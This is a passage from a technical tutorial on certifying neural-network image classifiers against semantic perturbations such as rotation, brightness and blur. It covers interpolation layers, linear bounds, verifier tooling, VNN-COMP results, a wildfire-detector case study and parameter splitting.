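The first factor is 1 when the sampling point lies in the pixel's column and falls to 0 one column away. The second does the same for rows. At any angle, at most four weights are above 0, and they sum to 1 when the sampling point is inside the image.

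For the output pixel at (0.5, 13.5), in the middle of the top edge, a 1° rotation moves the sampling point to about (0.736, 13.489). The input pixel at the original position gets a weight of 0.756, its right-hand neighbour gets 0.233, and the two pixels below them get 0.008 and 0.003.

As in the colour layers, the original pixel values x_k are constants, so only the weights vary. The weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the image's content, so Yang and colleagues can bound them once and reuse the bounds for a whole batch of images.

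Other geometric changes need only a different sampling point. For a horizontal shift of Δ pixels, u' = u − Δ, and for a horizontal shear of γ, u' = u − γ·v. Scaling by 1 + λ divides both coordinates by 1 + λ. All of these changes use the same interpolation, which causes most of the same difficulties.

### A proof covers one interpolation and one padding

Mohapatra and colleagues use a different blend. If d_k is the straight-line distance from the sampling point to pixel k, their weights are

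w_k = max(0, 1 − d_k) / (the sum of max(0, 1 − d_l) over all source pixels l).

Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

The two formulas agree when the sampling point lies on a row or column of pixels, but not in general. Suppose the point lies a quarter of a pixel to the right of a source pixel and a quarter of a pixel above it. Bilinear interpolation gives that pixel a weight of 0.5625, while the distance formula gives it 0.607. The diagonally opposite pixel gets a weight of 0.0625 from bilinear interpolation and 0 from the distance formula. If the opposite pixel is white and the rest are black, bilinear interpolation returns 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and the distance formula returns 0. A proof made with one formula therefore does not guarantee anything about images produced with the other.

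Padding, the rule that sets pixel values outside the image, can matter more. Yang and colleagues fill the outside with zeros (black) by default, while Mohapatra and colleagues extend the border pixels outwards. When a 28-by-28 image turns by 10°, the sampling point for its top right corner lies more than two pixels beyond the edge. If the background is white, zero padding turns that corner black, while extending the border keeps it white. The choice makes almost no difference for MNIST digits, because their borders are already black. Yang and colleagues change the rule without changing the formula by padding the original image far enough in every direction, applying the same interpolation, and cropping the result.

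Printed formulas can also differ in the direction and centre of the rotation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, a method that bounds each rotated pixel as a whole. In their formula for the sampling point, the sine has the opposite sign from the one in Mohapatra and colleagues' formula. This does not matter for a symmetric range such as −10° to 10°, but a proof for 0° to 10° covers clockwise turns under one formula and anticlockwise turns under the other. Cohen and colleagues also subtract n/2 from pixel positions that run from 1 to n. Taken literally, this places the centre half a pixel off along each axis, which shifts the image by about 0.12 pixels at 10°.

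A quarter turn of a square image is a good test for both mistakes. Every sampling point then lands exactly on a pixel, so the layer should return the original values in rearranged positions. If the centre is off or the turn goes the wrong way, the output will not match the correctly turned image. Both interpolation formulas and both padding rules give the same correct result here, so one should also compare the layer, at an angle such as 10°, with the software that will rotate the images in practice.

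### A bump for every pair of pixels

Mohapatra and colleagues describe the weight of one source pixel in a given output pixel as 0 for most angles θ, with a very small range in which it can go up to 1. The weight rises as the sampling point approaches the source pixel and falls as the point moves away.

This bump gets narrower with distance from the centre. The corner of a 28-by-28 image is about 19 pixels from the centre, so one degree of rotation moves its sampling point by about a third of a pixel. Under the distance formula, a source pixel has influence only while the sampling point is within one pixel of it, which is at most two pixels of the point's path, or about 6° of rotation. In a 224-by-224 image, a common size for photographs, the corner is about 158 pixels from the centre and one degree moves its sampling point by 2.75 pixels, so the whole bump spans less than three quarters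 of a degree.

Two straight lines cannot enclose such a bump closely. If the weight is 0 at both ends of the angle range and reaches 1 at its peak, the lower line can't be above 0 anywhere in between, and the upper line must be at least 1 at the peak. So the linear bounds allow every value from 0 to 1 at the peak, just as interval bounds would.

Narrower ranges of angles help because the pixel values never jump. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) notes that bilinear interpolation is continuous but can have sharp bends where the sampling point crosses from one group of pixels to the next. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the interpolation's rate of change is bounded. In a 28-by-28 image, the formulas above limit the change in any pixel to about 0.47 per degree. The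 bounds can therefore be made as close to the true values as needed by using a small enough range of angles.

The bends largely determine how small the range has to be. Between bends, the weights curve smoothly and the gap between the two lines shrinks with the square of the range, so halving the range leaves a quarter of the gap, but at a bend it leaves half.

As a colour change grows, each pixel's value follows a straight line with only a few bends. Under rotation, the value bends whenever the pixel's sampling point crosses a row or column of pixels, and these crossings happen at different angles for different points. By a rough count, the 784 sampling points of a 28-by-28 image together make well over a hundred crossings per degree.

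When the image is unrotated (θ = 0), every sampling point sits exactly on a pixel, so every output pixel has a bend at the peak of a bump. Proving clockwise and anticlockwise turns separately removes all of these bends, much as separate proofs for darkening and brightening do for black pixels.

### Two ways to encode the weights

The most direct way to write the layer is to follow the formula one operation at a time. The layers compute sin θ and cos θ, then the sampling point, then the absolute values and maxima, then the product of the row and column factors, and finally the weighted sum. The sampling point and the weighted sum are linear, so they need no relaxation, and the absolute values and maxima can be written exactly with ReLUs. This encoding works only with a verifier that also has relaxations for the sine, the cosine and the product, because ReLUs can't represent them exactly.

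Some operations loosen the bounds much more than others. Over a range of 1° either way, the cosine changes by only 0.00015, which moves the sampling point by about 0.002 pixels, so relaxing the sine and cosine loosens the bounds very little on narrow ranges. Relaxing the product loosens them a lot on wide ranges. If both factors can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then when each is 0.5, the usual linear bounds allow the product to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although it is actually 0.25. If each factor can vary by only 0.1, the bounds at the midpoint are just 0.005 apart. On narrow ranges, the absolute values and maxima loosen the bounds most, because their graphs have bends.

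These losses accumulate because each relaxation takes the loosened output of the one before. Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason operator-by-operator methods often produce loose bounds. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) verify controllers that steer simulated machines from camera images. They say that applying CROWN directly to geometric transformations can need intractable amounts of memory and give "vacuously loose bounds". They offer this as a reason for using purpose-built pixel bounds instead, but their experiments do not measure either problem.

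A rotation layer can take a lot of memory because it has a weight for every pair of output and source pixels. A 28-by-28 image needs 784 × 784 weights, or 614,656. A 100-by-100 image, the largest size that Estornell and colleagues use, needs 100 million. Yang and colleagues report that over a narrow range of angles, typically more than 99% of the weights are 0, and they store only the rest. A general-purpose verifier that builds the full table gets no benefit from these zeros.

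Mohapatra and colleagues instead treat each weight as a single activation function of θ alone, with a custom pair of linear bounds for each weight. These lines bound the weight directly, so looseness doesn't accumulate across the sine, the product and the other operations. However, this requires deriving valid bounds for an awkward function, and a mistake there makes the verifier unsound. The operator-by-operator version uses only relaxations that the verifier already has.

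Published accounts differ on which encoding Semantify-NN uses. Cohen and colleagues class it as an operator-by-operator method that relies on interval bounds, but Mohapatra and colleagues describe custom linear bounds on each weight. Yang and colleagues compare their method's speed with that of a Semantify-NN algorithm that computes interval bounds on rotated images. The released program may therefore differ from the published description, so anyone reusing it should check which kind of bound it passes to the classifier.

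### A grey image that seems to change

Both encodings share a weakness that better linear bounds on the individual weights cannot remove. It appears even in an image where every pixel is 0.5, which rotation leaves unchanged except for any black that zero padding adds at the edges.

Suppose that a sampling point starts on a pixel and moves along the row by t, where t can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. For the pixel at the top edge of a 28-by-28 image, this is roughly what a rotation of up to 2.1° either way does. Three source pixels are involved, and both interpolation formulas give them the same weights:

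- The middle pixel has the weight 1 − |t|, which lies between 0.5 and 1.
- The right-hand pixel has the weight max(0, t), which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- The left-hand pixel has the weight max(0, −t), which also lies between 0 and 0.5.

The weights sum to 1 for every t, so the output is always 0.5.

Interval bounds set every weight to its lowest value, then every weight to its highest. The lowest values sum to 0.5 and the highest to 2, so the output seems to lie between 0.25 and 1.

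Linear bounds do better, but they still miss the true answer. The tightest lines that enclose each weight separately are

0.5 ≤ middle weight ≤ 1

0.5·t ≤ right-hand weight ≤ 0.5·t + 0.25

−0.5·t ≤ left-hand weight ≤ −0.5·t + 0.25.

When the verifier adds up the bounds on the weights, the terms in t cancel, and the sum of the weights lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying by 0.5 gives an output between 0.25 and 0.75. The verifier must then prove that the classifier's answer holds even if this pixel gets darker or lighter by 0.25. It also lets other pixels vary by similar amounts, each independently of the rest.

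The lines follow each weight's trend as t changes, but they leave a gap around the true weight, and the verifier allows every weight to take its worst value within its lines at once. At t = 0, for example, the upper lines allow weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.25, when the true weights are 1, 0 and 0. The division in Mohapatra and colleagues' formula makes the true weights sum to 1, but bounding each weight with its own pair of lines loses that constraint.

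Yang and colleagues give a small example of the same effect. They enlarge or shrink a 3-by-3 image by up to 2% and bound the weights with intervals. The corner pixel is 0.55, and the pixels that can blend into it are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. No blend of these can exceed 0.55, but the computed upper bound is 0.57.

The error in the grey image is proportional to both the range and the brightness, so it is 0 where the image is black. If the point moves by at most r in either direction and every pixel has the value x, the computed output runs from x·(1 − r) to x·(1 + r). For a grey of 0.5, keeping the error within 0.01 requires r to be at most 0.02, which is a rotation of less than 0.1° at the top edge of a 28-by-28 image.

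In a single pass, without splitting the angle range, Mohapatra and colleagues certified average rotations of between 0.17° and 0.63° on ordinarily trained MNIST networks, and less than 0.01° on those for CIFAR-10. At 0.01°, even the corner sampling points of a CIFAR-10 image move by less than 0.004 pixels. The black background of MNIST probably accounts for part of the difference, although the networks also differ. A year earlier, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly and gave what they describe as the first proofs of robustness to rotation with linear interpolation. To get these proofs, they had to combine DeepPoly with a form of partitioning that divides the angle range.

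Part of the looseness disappears if one writes the missing fact into the layer. Because the weights sum to 1, the output pixel equals

c + the sum of w_k·(x_k − c)

for any constant c. If c is the value of a source pixel near the sampling point, the terms in the sum contain only the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the grey image they are all 0, and the bound is exactly 0.5. With zero padding, the pixels outside the image have to appear in the sum as black pixels, or the weights near the edge will not add up to 1. Neither Mohapatra and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues use this form in their printed formulas.

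The rewriting helps most in smooth areas such as sky or road, but leaves a substantial gap at a sharp edge. For example, if the left-hand and middle pixels are white and the right-hand one is black, the original sum has a gap of 0.75 between its upper and lower lines for t between −0.5 and 0.5. With c = 1, the output becomes 1 minus the right-hand weight, and the gap falls to 0.25. The remaining gap comes from the bend in that one weight, and only a narrower range of angles can reduce it.

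## Attaching the layers to a verifier

Most verifiers read two files, one holding the network and the other the property to prove. Semantic perturbations need no special support in either file. The first holds the composed network, and the second sets limits on its inputs, which are the perturbation parameters instead of the pixels.

### Building the query

For a brightness and contrast change to one image, the steps are:

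1. Compute the constants from the image. Here they are just the pixel values, but a hue change needs each pixel's hue, smallest channel and spread.
2. Write the perturbation layers with those constants as weights and biases. Here these are the two ReLUs per pixel value derived earlier, followed by the subtraction.
3. Reshape the result into an image and pass it to the classifier, along with any normalisation the classifier expects. Set the classifier to evaluation mode, because layers such as dropout behave differently in training.
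4. Make the two parameters the only input, so that the composed network takes two numbers and returns the class scores.
5. Export the network to ONNX, a standard file format for networks, and write the parameter box and the output condition in VNN-LIB, the matching format for properties.
6. Run the verifier. To find the certified range, repeat the run with a larger box after a success and a smaller one after a failure.

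A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the desired behaviour. Suppose that the two pixels from the earlier brightness example are themselves the scores of two classes. The file is then:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -0.2))
(assert (<= X_0 0.2))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

X_0 is the brightness shift, and the last line describes a shift at which the rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. A result of "unsat" means no such shift exists, so the property holds, while "sat" means the verifier has found one. With more classes, the last line becomes a list of alternatives, one for each rival.

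Because the image is part of the weights, each image needs its own network file. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark of this type for bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image. One fully connected layer turns 16 parameters into a CIFAR-10 image, which then goes to a classifier with eight convolutional layers.

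Making the image a second input, with equal lower and upper limits for each pixel, avoids the need for separate files. A benchmark from the team behind the verifier Marabou does this for sheared handwritten digits. Its network has 792 inputs, eight more than the 784 pixels of a digit, and a single file serves all 72 queries. But the contrast term ε_c·x then becomes a product of two inputs, which the verifier must support even though x is fixed.

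A box also cannot express every limit on the parameters. To allow only changes where |ε_b| + |ε_c| is at most 0.1, one can add that sum to the network as an extra output and put the limit in the property file. The verifier then ignores any misclassification outside the limit.

### Choosing the type of bounds

With interval arithmetic and an unsplit range, the perturbation layers give no tighter bounds than a pixel box, because the intervals lose the link between the pixels at the first layer, as in the two-pixel example. However, if no pixel reaches a clipping limit, the brightness layer and the classifier's first layer are both linear, and one can multiply them into a single layer before running the verifier. Intervals then give the correct margin in the two-pixel example. Merging the layers preserves the link only as far as the classifier's first ReLU.

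Linear bounds preserve the pixels' shared dependence on the parameters through the whole network, provided that the verifier carries the bounds back to the parameters. The verifier also needs a range for the input of every ReLU before it can bound that ReLU between two lines. Some tools offer a faster mode that computes these ranges with intervals, but this brings back much of the looseness of the pixel box. For a composed network, it is better to compute the ranges with linear bounds too.

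A complete verifier needs operations that it can encode exactly or split into easier cases. Colour and lighting layers suit it because they contain only weighted sums and ReLUs. The verifier has to consider both cases of a ReLU (zero or active) in a brightness layer only at pixels close to black or white.

Rotation is much harder to encode exactly. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found that interpolation can be written as a mixed-integer program, but one with too many yes-or-no variables for their solver. For shifts of less than a pixel, they used a pixel box instead. A proof on that box covers every interpolation method whose results stay inside it, but must also cover many images that no shift produces.

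Some changes that look discrete also benefit from an exact encoding. *OccRob* (2023) expresses occlusion as four layers in front of the classifier. It is meant for verifiers based on SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. A patch of one fixed colour needs four inputs. If each covered pixel can take its own colour, each colour channel of each covered pixel adds an input, so a 5-by-5 patch on a greyscale image needs 29 inputs. The encoding helps here because one could enumerate the patch's positions but not all its possible colourings.

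### What current tools support

Anyone starting now would probably rebuild Mohapatra and colleagues' layers instead of running their released code, which they tested with TensorFlow 1.10 and 1.12. Those versions date from 2018, and several of today's leading verifiers work with PyTorch.

The most widely applicable of these is α,β-CROWN, which computes its linear bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. The library accepts general computation graphs, meaning any arrangement of supported operations, not just a chain of layers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list trigonometric functions, sigmoids and pooling among the supported operations. Users can add a new operation by deriving a pair of linear bounds for it, as Mohapatra and colleagues did for rotation weights and as Super-DeepG does with a custom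 first layer.

When the first proof attempt fails, α,β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound, which cuts the range of one neuron in two and tries to prove the property on each part. It cuts a ReLU at 0 because the function is linear on both sides. No cut makes a sine or a product linear, so the best place to cut is less obvious. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method for such operations that is now part of α,β-CROWN. Before verification, for each of many possible ranges, GenBaB finds the cut that leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines and stores it in a table. During verification, it looks up the cuts and estimates which neuron's cut would improve the final bound most.

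On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, GenBaB raised the share of properties verified from 4% to 60%. It can also split the input ranges of a multiplication. For two factors between 0 and 1, splitting one at 0.5 reduces the gap between the linear bounds at the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.25. A rotation layer written one step at a time uses both sines and multiplications. But the examples that Shi and colleagues highlight are sine networks, language and vision models, and a power-grid problem, none of which has the hundreds of thousands of narrow bumps found in a rotation layer.

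VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on shared benchmarks. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 out of 2,400 points. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814, and Marabou did not enter.

One entry, SuperSimple, uses only basic linear bounds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and an optimised version of it, and stops. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. A composed network with one or two inputs suits such a simple tool, because splitting the parameter ranges can replace much of branch-and-bound.

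The rankings are only a rough guide for semantic perturbations. The competition has a camera-motion benchmark, MetaRoom, but its projection lies outside the network. MetaRoom precomputes the lowest and highest value of every pixel as the camera moves, so the verifier receives a 32-by-56 colour image with 5,376 separate pixel ranges. This is a pixel box, so no tool can use the fact that one number controls the whole image. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025°.

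Other benchmarks come closer to a composed network. In one, a trained generator turns five numbers into a picture of the road ahead, and a second network estimates the distance to the vehicle in it. In another, a generator and a steering network together map four numbers to a control signal for a taxiing aircraft. The bias-field networks are now used only as starting points for a benchmark that rewrites networks to make them harder to verify. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe puts a hue, contrast or rotation layer in front of a classifier.

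### When an operation is not supported

If the operation depends only on the fixed image, one can compute it beforehand, as with the conversion from RGB to hue. If it depends on the parameters, a different choice of parameters may remove it. For example, a camera's projection divides by distance, which no ReLU network can compute exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) removed this division in *NNLander-VeriF*, where a network lands an aircraft from camera images. Instead of the aircraft's position and pitch, they used the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge as inputs. A ReLU network with hand-set weights can draw the edge from these positions, so the composed network maps them to the steering command without the division.

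This makes the verifier's box harder to interpret, because it now describes where the runway appears in the picture and has to be translated back into aircraft positions. There are also five inputs for a state with only four numbers. The fifth is a combination of products of the other four, but a box lets it vary independently. The proof therefore also covers input combinations that no aircraft position could produce. It is still sound, but the extra combinations can make the property harder to prove.

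A third possibility is to replace the operation with straight segments and bound the error. Gamma correction, for example, changes a pixel value x to x^γ, which for a fixed x is a smooth curve in γ. If γ runs from 0.8 to 1.2, straight segments can join the points on the curve at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, using three ReLUs per pixel. A segment of width h differs from the curve by at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative. The second derivative is (ln x)²·x^γ, which stays below 0.85 for every pixel value, so the error is at most 0.0011, or about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale. The segments never lie below the curve, so giving each pixel an extra input between −0.0011 and 0 extends the proof to the true gamma correction.

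The remaining option is to train a small network to approximate the operation. This works even if the operation is a simulation with no convenient formula, but the approximation error has no guaranteed bound without a separate proof.

### A wildfire detector with a learned blur model

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) used both a fixed layer and a learned imitation on an industrial system, an airborne wildfire detector with infrared sensors. The defence company Elbit Systems developed the detector and collaborated with the Hebrew University on the project. One network in the detector picks out suspicious regions. A second receives two consecutive 25-by-25 crops of a region and returns a confidence that a fire has appeared in the later one. The team verified the second network, which has about 92,000 weights.

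The first property is that a stronger fire signal should not lower the confidence. For a background b and a fire pattern t, the added layer takes the signal strength s as its only input and computes b + s·t, so its weights are t and its bias is b. The strength runs from 1 to 2, and the output condition is that the confidence never drops below its value at s = 1.

The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the sensor's optics spread its light over a 5-by-5 patch, and the spread varies between units. The manufacturer's simulation computes the patch from three numbers, which are the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel and a blur parameter. The team added the fire's intensity as a fourth. The simulation uses operations that verifiers do not support, so the team trained a network with about 18,500 weights to reproduce its output. A fixed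 layer then inserts the patch into the background. The property holds if the confidence stays above the detection threshold for every combination of the four numbers within given ranges.

The team ran α,β-CROWN on 2,011 backgrounds for each property. (The paper also gives the number of blur queries as 1,698, but the outcomes add up to 2,011.)

| Property | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout | Average time per proof |
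|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger signal | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 | 237 seconds |
| Blur | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 | 8,014 seconds |

The blur queries were much harder, even though each had a GPU and a four-hour limit, while the signal queries ran on a single processor core. The paper's average of 2,188 seconds for all blur queries understates the difference because it counts each timeout as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours. The extra inputs probably explain part of the difference, but the blur network also adds ReLUs, whereas the signal layer is linear.

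The 877 counterexamples for the stronger signal are hard to interpret. The two sides of the condition are equal at s = 1, so a rounding error near that point could look like a violation. A real fall in confidence would also count as a violation even if it were too small to matter. Refaeli and colleagues do not give the sizes of the falls, so it is unclear how many would affect a real alarm. The condition also allows some falls, such as one between s = 1.5 and s = 1.6, as long as the confidence stays above its starting value.

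The 548 proofs for blur cover only the imitation of the manufacturer's model, so the main question is whether the imitation is close enough. Refaeli and colleagues call its error negligible because the training and validation errors were below the sensor's noise floor. That is good evidence that the imitation is usually accurate, but the validation set is a finite sample, so the error could be larger at parameter values between the samples. Even a small error can matter if the confidence is just above the threshold, since the proof leaves no allowance for any difference between the two models' patches. The team lists verification of the blur network as future work.

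Counterexamples are easier to confirm. One can put the four numbers into the manufacturer's simulation, insert the resulting patch and run the detector. If the confidence is still below the threshold, the failure is real, however inaccurate the imitation is.

For the proofs to cover the manufacturer's model, we would need a guaranteed limit e on the network's error at each of the 25 pixels. Each pixel in the patch could then have an extra input between −e and e, as in the gamma example, which would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 29. Finding e requires limits on how fast the simulation and the network can change between sampled points. This would be easier if the network didn't have to imitate the effect of intensity, because it would then learn a function of three numbers instead of four. Intensity only multiplies the patch, so a separate multiplication could apply it, and α,β-CROWN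 supports multiplication.

However, 62% of the blur queries already time out, and adding 25 inputs could reduce the number of proofs further. A first step that needs less computation would be to require the confidence to exceed the threshold by a small margin, based on the largest change that the imitation error causes in tests. This would exclude cases where the confidence barely exceeds the threshold, but it would still not be a proof about the manufacturer's model.

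### Checks before trusting a run

The most useful check is to compare the composed network with the software that will produce the images in practice. The production code applies the change at a few hundred parameter values, including the ends of the range, and the classifier scores the resulting images. These scores can then be compared with those from the exported ONNX file. Testing the exported file also catches errors that the export introduced. The comparison would expose the mistakes in the published colour formulas, as well as a rotation that turns the wrong way.

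A test at zero change can miss a perturbation in the wrong place. Many classifiers normalise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, often around 0.25. If a brightness shift of 0.1 is added after this step instead of before it, it corresponds to a shift of only 0.025 in the image, and the proof covers a quarter of the intended range. The error doesn't show up at zero shift because both placements give the same scores. The same problem arises if the production code rotates a large photograph and then shrinks it, but the layer rotates the small version.

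Rounding creates a smaller difference between the perturbation layers and production code, which usually stores the changed image with 8 bits per channel. This moves each value by up to half a step, or about 0.002. The layers do not round, so a proof about them does not cover the rounded images that the classifier will receive. To cover those images, one can add an independent input between −0.002 and 0.002 to each pixel after the clip. The verifier then has an input for every pixel again, which makes the proof harder, though the noise is much smaller than in most pixel-box problems. If the code cuts off the fraction instead of rounding, the added input must range from about −0.004 to 0.

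Rounding also happens inside the verifier. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result therefore depends on the order of operations. In single precision, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) uses such errors to find inputs that violate properties which complete verifiers had reported as proved. It also produces wrong results from CROWN, but only by altering the network's structure or weights.

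In an ordinary network, whose weights were not designed by an attacker, errors of this kind should mainly matter when the margin is close to zero. Requiring a lower bound of, say, 0.001 instead of 0 is a sensible precaution, though not a guarantee. PyRAT's developers claim that its results on a CPU account for rounding. The deployed classifier may still run on different hardware, where its scores can differ slightly from those the verifier analysed.

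For VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for borderline counterexamples. The organisers rerun each one in a fixed version of the ONNX software and require its inputs to lie exactly within the stated limits. If its outputs violate the property only with an allowed error of 0.0001, the organisers do not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Counterexamples for a composed network are worth rerunning in the same way, and the changed image is worth looking at afterwards.

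Verifiers also have bugs, and some can return "unsat" without a proof. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. SobolBox bases its "unsat" answers on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes them as unsound. NNV, which came fifth, has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

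A simple way to test the whole setup is to widen the parameter box until a grid search finds a misclassification, then run the verifier on that box. If it returns "unsat", the setup contains an error. With custom relaxations, one should also run the network at many parameter values and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. This can reveal an error in a hand-derived bound even when the final answer is correct. The verifier ACT includes a check of this kind.

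## Splitting the parameter range

When a verifier returns "unknown" for a range of parameters, one can split the range and try to prove each part separately. Splitting raised the certified hue shift for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network from 24° of the colour wheel to 108°. Rotation depends on splitting even more, because a single pass certified less than one degree on ordinarily trained networks.

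Narrower parts help because they shrink the gap between each ReLU's two lines. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) shows that the final bound loses at most the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. If a ReLU's input runs from −1 to 3, the gap is 0.75. If that input changes linearly with the parameter, halving the parameter range gives one part from −1 to 1, with a gap of 0.5, and one from 1 to 3, with no gap. The ranges in deeper layers also tighten, because the verifier computes them from the earlier bounds.

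For some ranges, however, tighter bounds are not enough, because no single pass can cover the whole range.

### Why one pass cannot cover some ranges

Suppose a bright dot moves along a row of three pixels. The image starts as (1, 0, 0), passes through (0, 1, 0) and ends as (0, 0, 1). In between, two neighbouring pixels share the dot's brightness. Let the classifier's margin be

|p_1 − p_3| + p_2 − 0.4,

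which a small ReLU network can compute because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The margin is 0.6 at every position of the dot, so the classifier is robust to the movement. But the average of the first and last images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), where the margin is −0.4. No position of the dot produces that image, yet it prevents a proof in one pass.

The reason is a theorem by Mohapatra and colleagues. In one pass, a linear-bound verifier uses the same pair of lines for a given ReLU over the whole set of images. If such a pass certifies a set of images, it also certifies every pixel-by-pixel average of them. The proof follows the average through the network:

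1. Take two images y and z from the set, and let x be their average. The first layer computes weighted sums, so each of its neurons receives an input for x that is the average of its inputs for y and z. Both of those lie in the neuron's computed range, so the average does too.
2. The two lines enclose the ReLU over that whole range, so they are also valid for x.
3. The verifier bounds each input to the next layer by linear functions of the pixels. The value of a linear function at x is the average of its values at y and z, so the bounds for x stay inside the computed range, and the next set of lines is valid as well. The same step works for every later layer.
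4. At the output, the verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin that is positive at y and at z. At x it equals the average of two positive numbers, so the pass has certified x.

The argument also works for weighted averages of any number of images. Together these averages form the convex hull of the set.

Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two rotated images of a 3 whose average looks like an 8. If the classifier labels the average as an 8, a sound verifier cannot prove in a single pass that both images are labelled 3, because the proof would also cover the average. The example describes how an ideal classifier should behave and doesn't measure how often real classifiers run into the problem.

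In the dot example, splitting the movement at the middle pixel solves the problem. On the left half, p_3 is 0 and p_1 − p_3 is never negative, so neither ReLU needs a relaxation, and the verifier obtains the exact margin of 0.6. The right half also needs no relaxation and gives the same margin.

Purpose-built pixel bounds followed by one linear pass face the same limit. Such a method encloses each pixel between two linear functions of the parameter. The images that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex set, and since that set contains every transformed image, it also contains their averages. For the dot, even the tightest lines allow the image (0.5, 0, 0.5) at the midpoint. A complete verifier for the classifier would not help, because the misclassified image is in the set it receives. Piecewise linear bounds avoid this limit only if the region between them is not convex, and the verifier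 must then handle the region's pieces separately, which is also a form of splitting. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) describes existing geometric verifiers as splitting large ranges into smaller ones.

How much the theorem matters depends on the change. If brightness varies and no pixel clips, the images lie on a straight line, so any average of them is also a brightness change and the theorem adds nothing to what must be proved. Under hue shifts, the images follow a path with bends, so some averages lie off it. Rotation is the worst case, because the average of two rotated images usually shows two faint copies of the object.

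### Explicit and implicit splitting

Explicit splitting cuts the parameter range into S parts and runs a full proof on each, with each part given to the verifier as a separate input box. Neighbouring parts share an endpoint so that no value falls between them. The search for a certified range starts at zero, moves outwards, and stops at the first part where the proof fails.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of parts, S, although the parts can be verified in parallel. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a few parts were enough for colour changes. For rotation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they estimated that good results would take about 40,000 parts. If these cover a quarter turn, each part would be about 0.002° wide.

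Their alternative, implicit splitting, uses many small parts but only one relaxation:

1. Cut the range into S small parts.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, compute a range on every part.
3. Merge these into one range per neuron, from the lowest value on any part to the highest.
4. Build one pair of lines for each neuron from the merged range, and use it for all the parts.
5. Repeat this for each later layer. The final bound is the lowest that any part gives.

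Most of the computation in a linear-bound verifier goes into building the large matrices that carry the bounds back through the network. Explicit splitting builds these matrices S times, while implicit splitting builds them once. Mohapatra and colleagues say that, when S is large, this reduces the factor by which splitting multiplies the computation from S to about 1. The verifier still has to evaluate the shared bounds on each part.

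The uniformly grey image from the rotation layer shows why splitting helps. When a sampling point could move by half a pixel either way, bounding the three weights with separate lines allowed the output pixel to lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, although it is always 0.5. Suppose a neuron in the classifier subtracts 0.6 from that pixel. Its computed input runs from −0.35 to 0.15, so its ReLU needs a relaxation with a gap of 0.105. With two implicit parts that meet at zero movement, every weight is a straight line on each part. The verifier then computes the pixel as exactly 0.5 on both parts, so the merged input is −0.1 and the ReLU needs no relaxation.

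Implicit splitting therefore removes looseness that comes from the perturbation layer, but not the limit set by the averages, because all the parts share one relaxation and the theorem still applies. In the dot example, no number of implicit parts can raise the bound above −0.4, but two explicit parts are enough.

### What splitting did for rotation

Mohapatra and colleagues first certified rotations in a single pass with 1, 5 and 10 implicit parts. They then combined the two methods by cutting the range into explicit intervals of 0.5° and dividing each into 100 implicit parts. The table lists the average certified angle in degrees and the average angle at which a grid attack first succeeded.

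| Network | 1 part | 5 implicit | 10 implicit | 0.5° intervals, 100 implicit | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.627 | 1.505 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024, trained against pixel noise | 1.376 | 2.253 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.397 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2048 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
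| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
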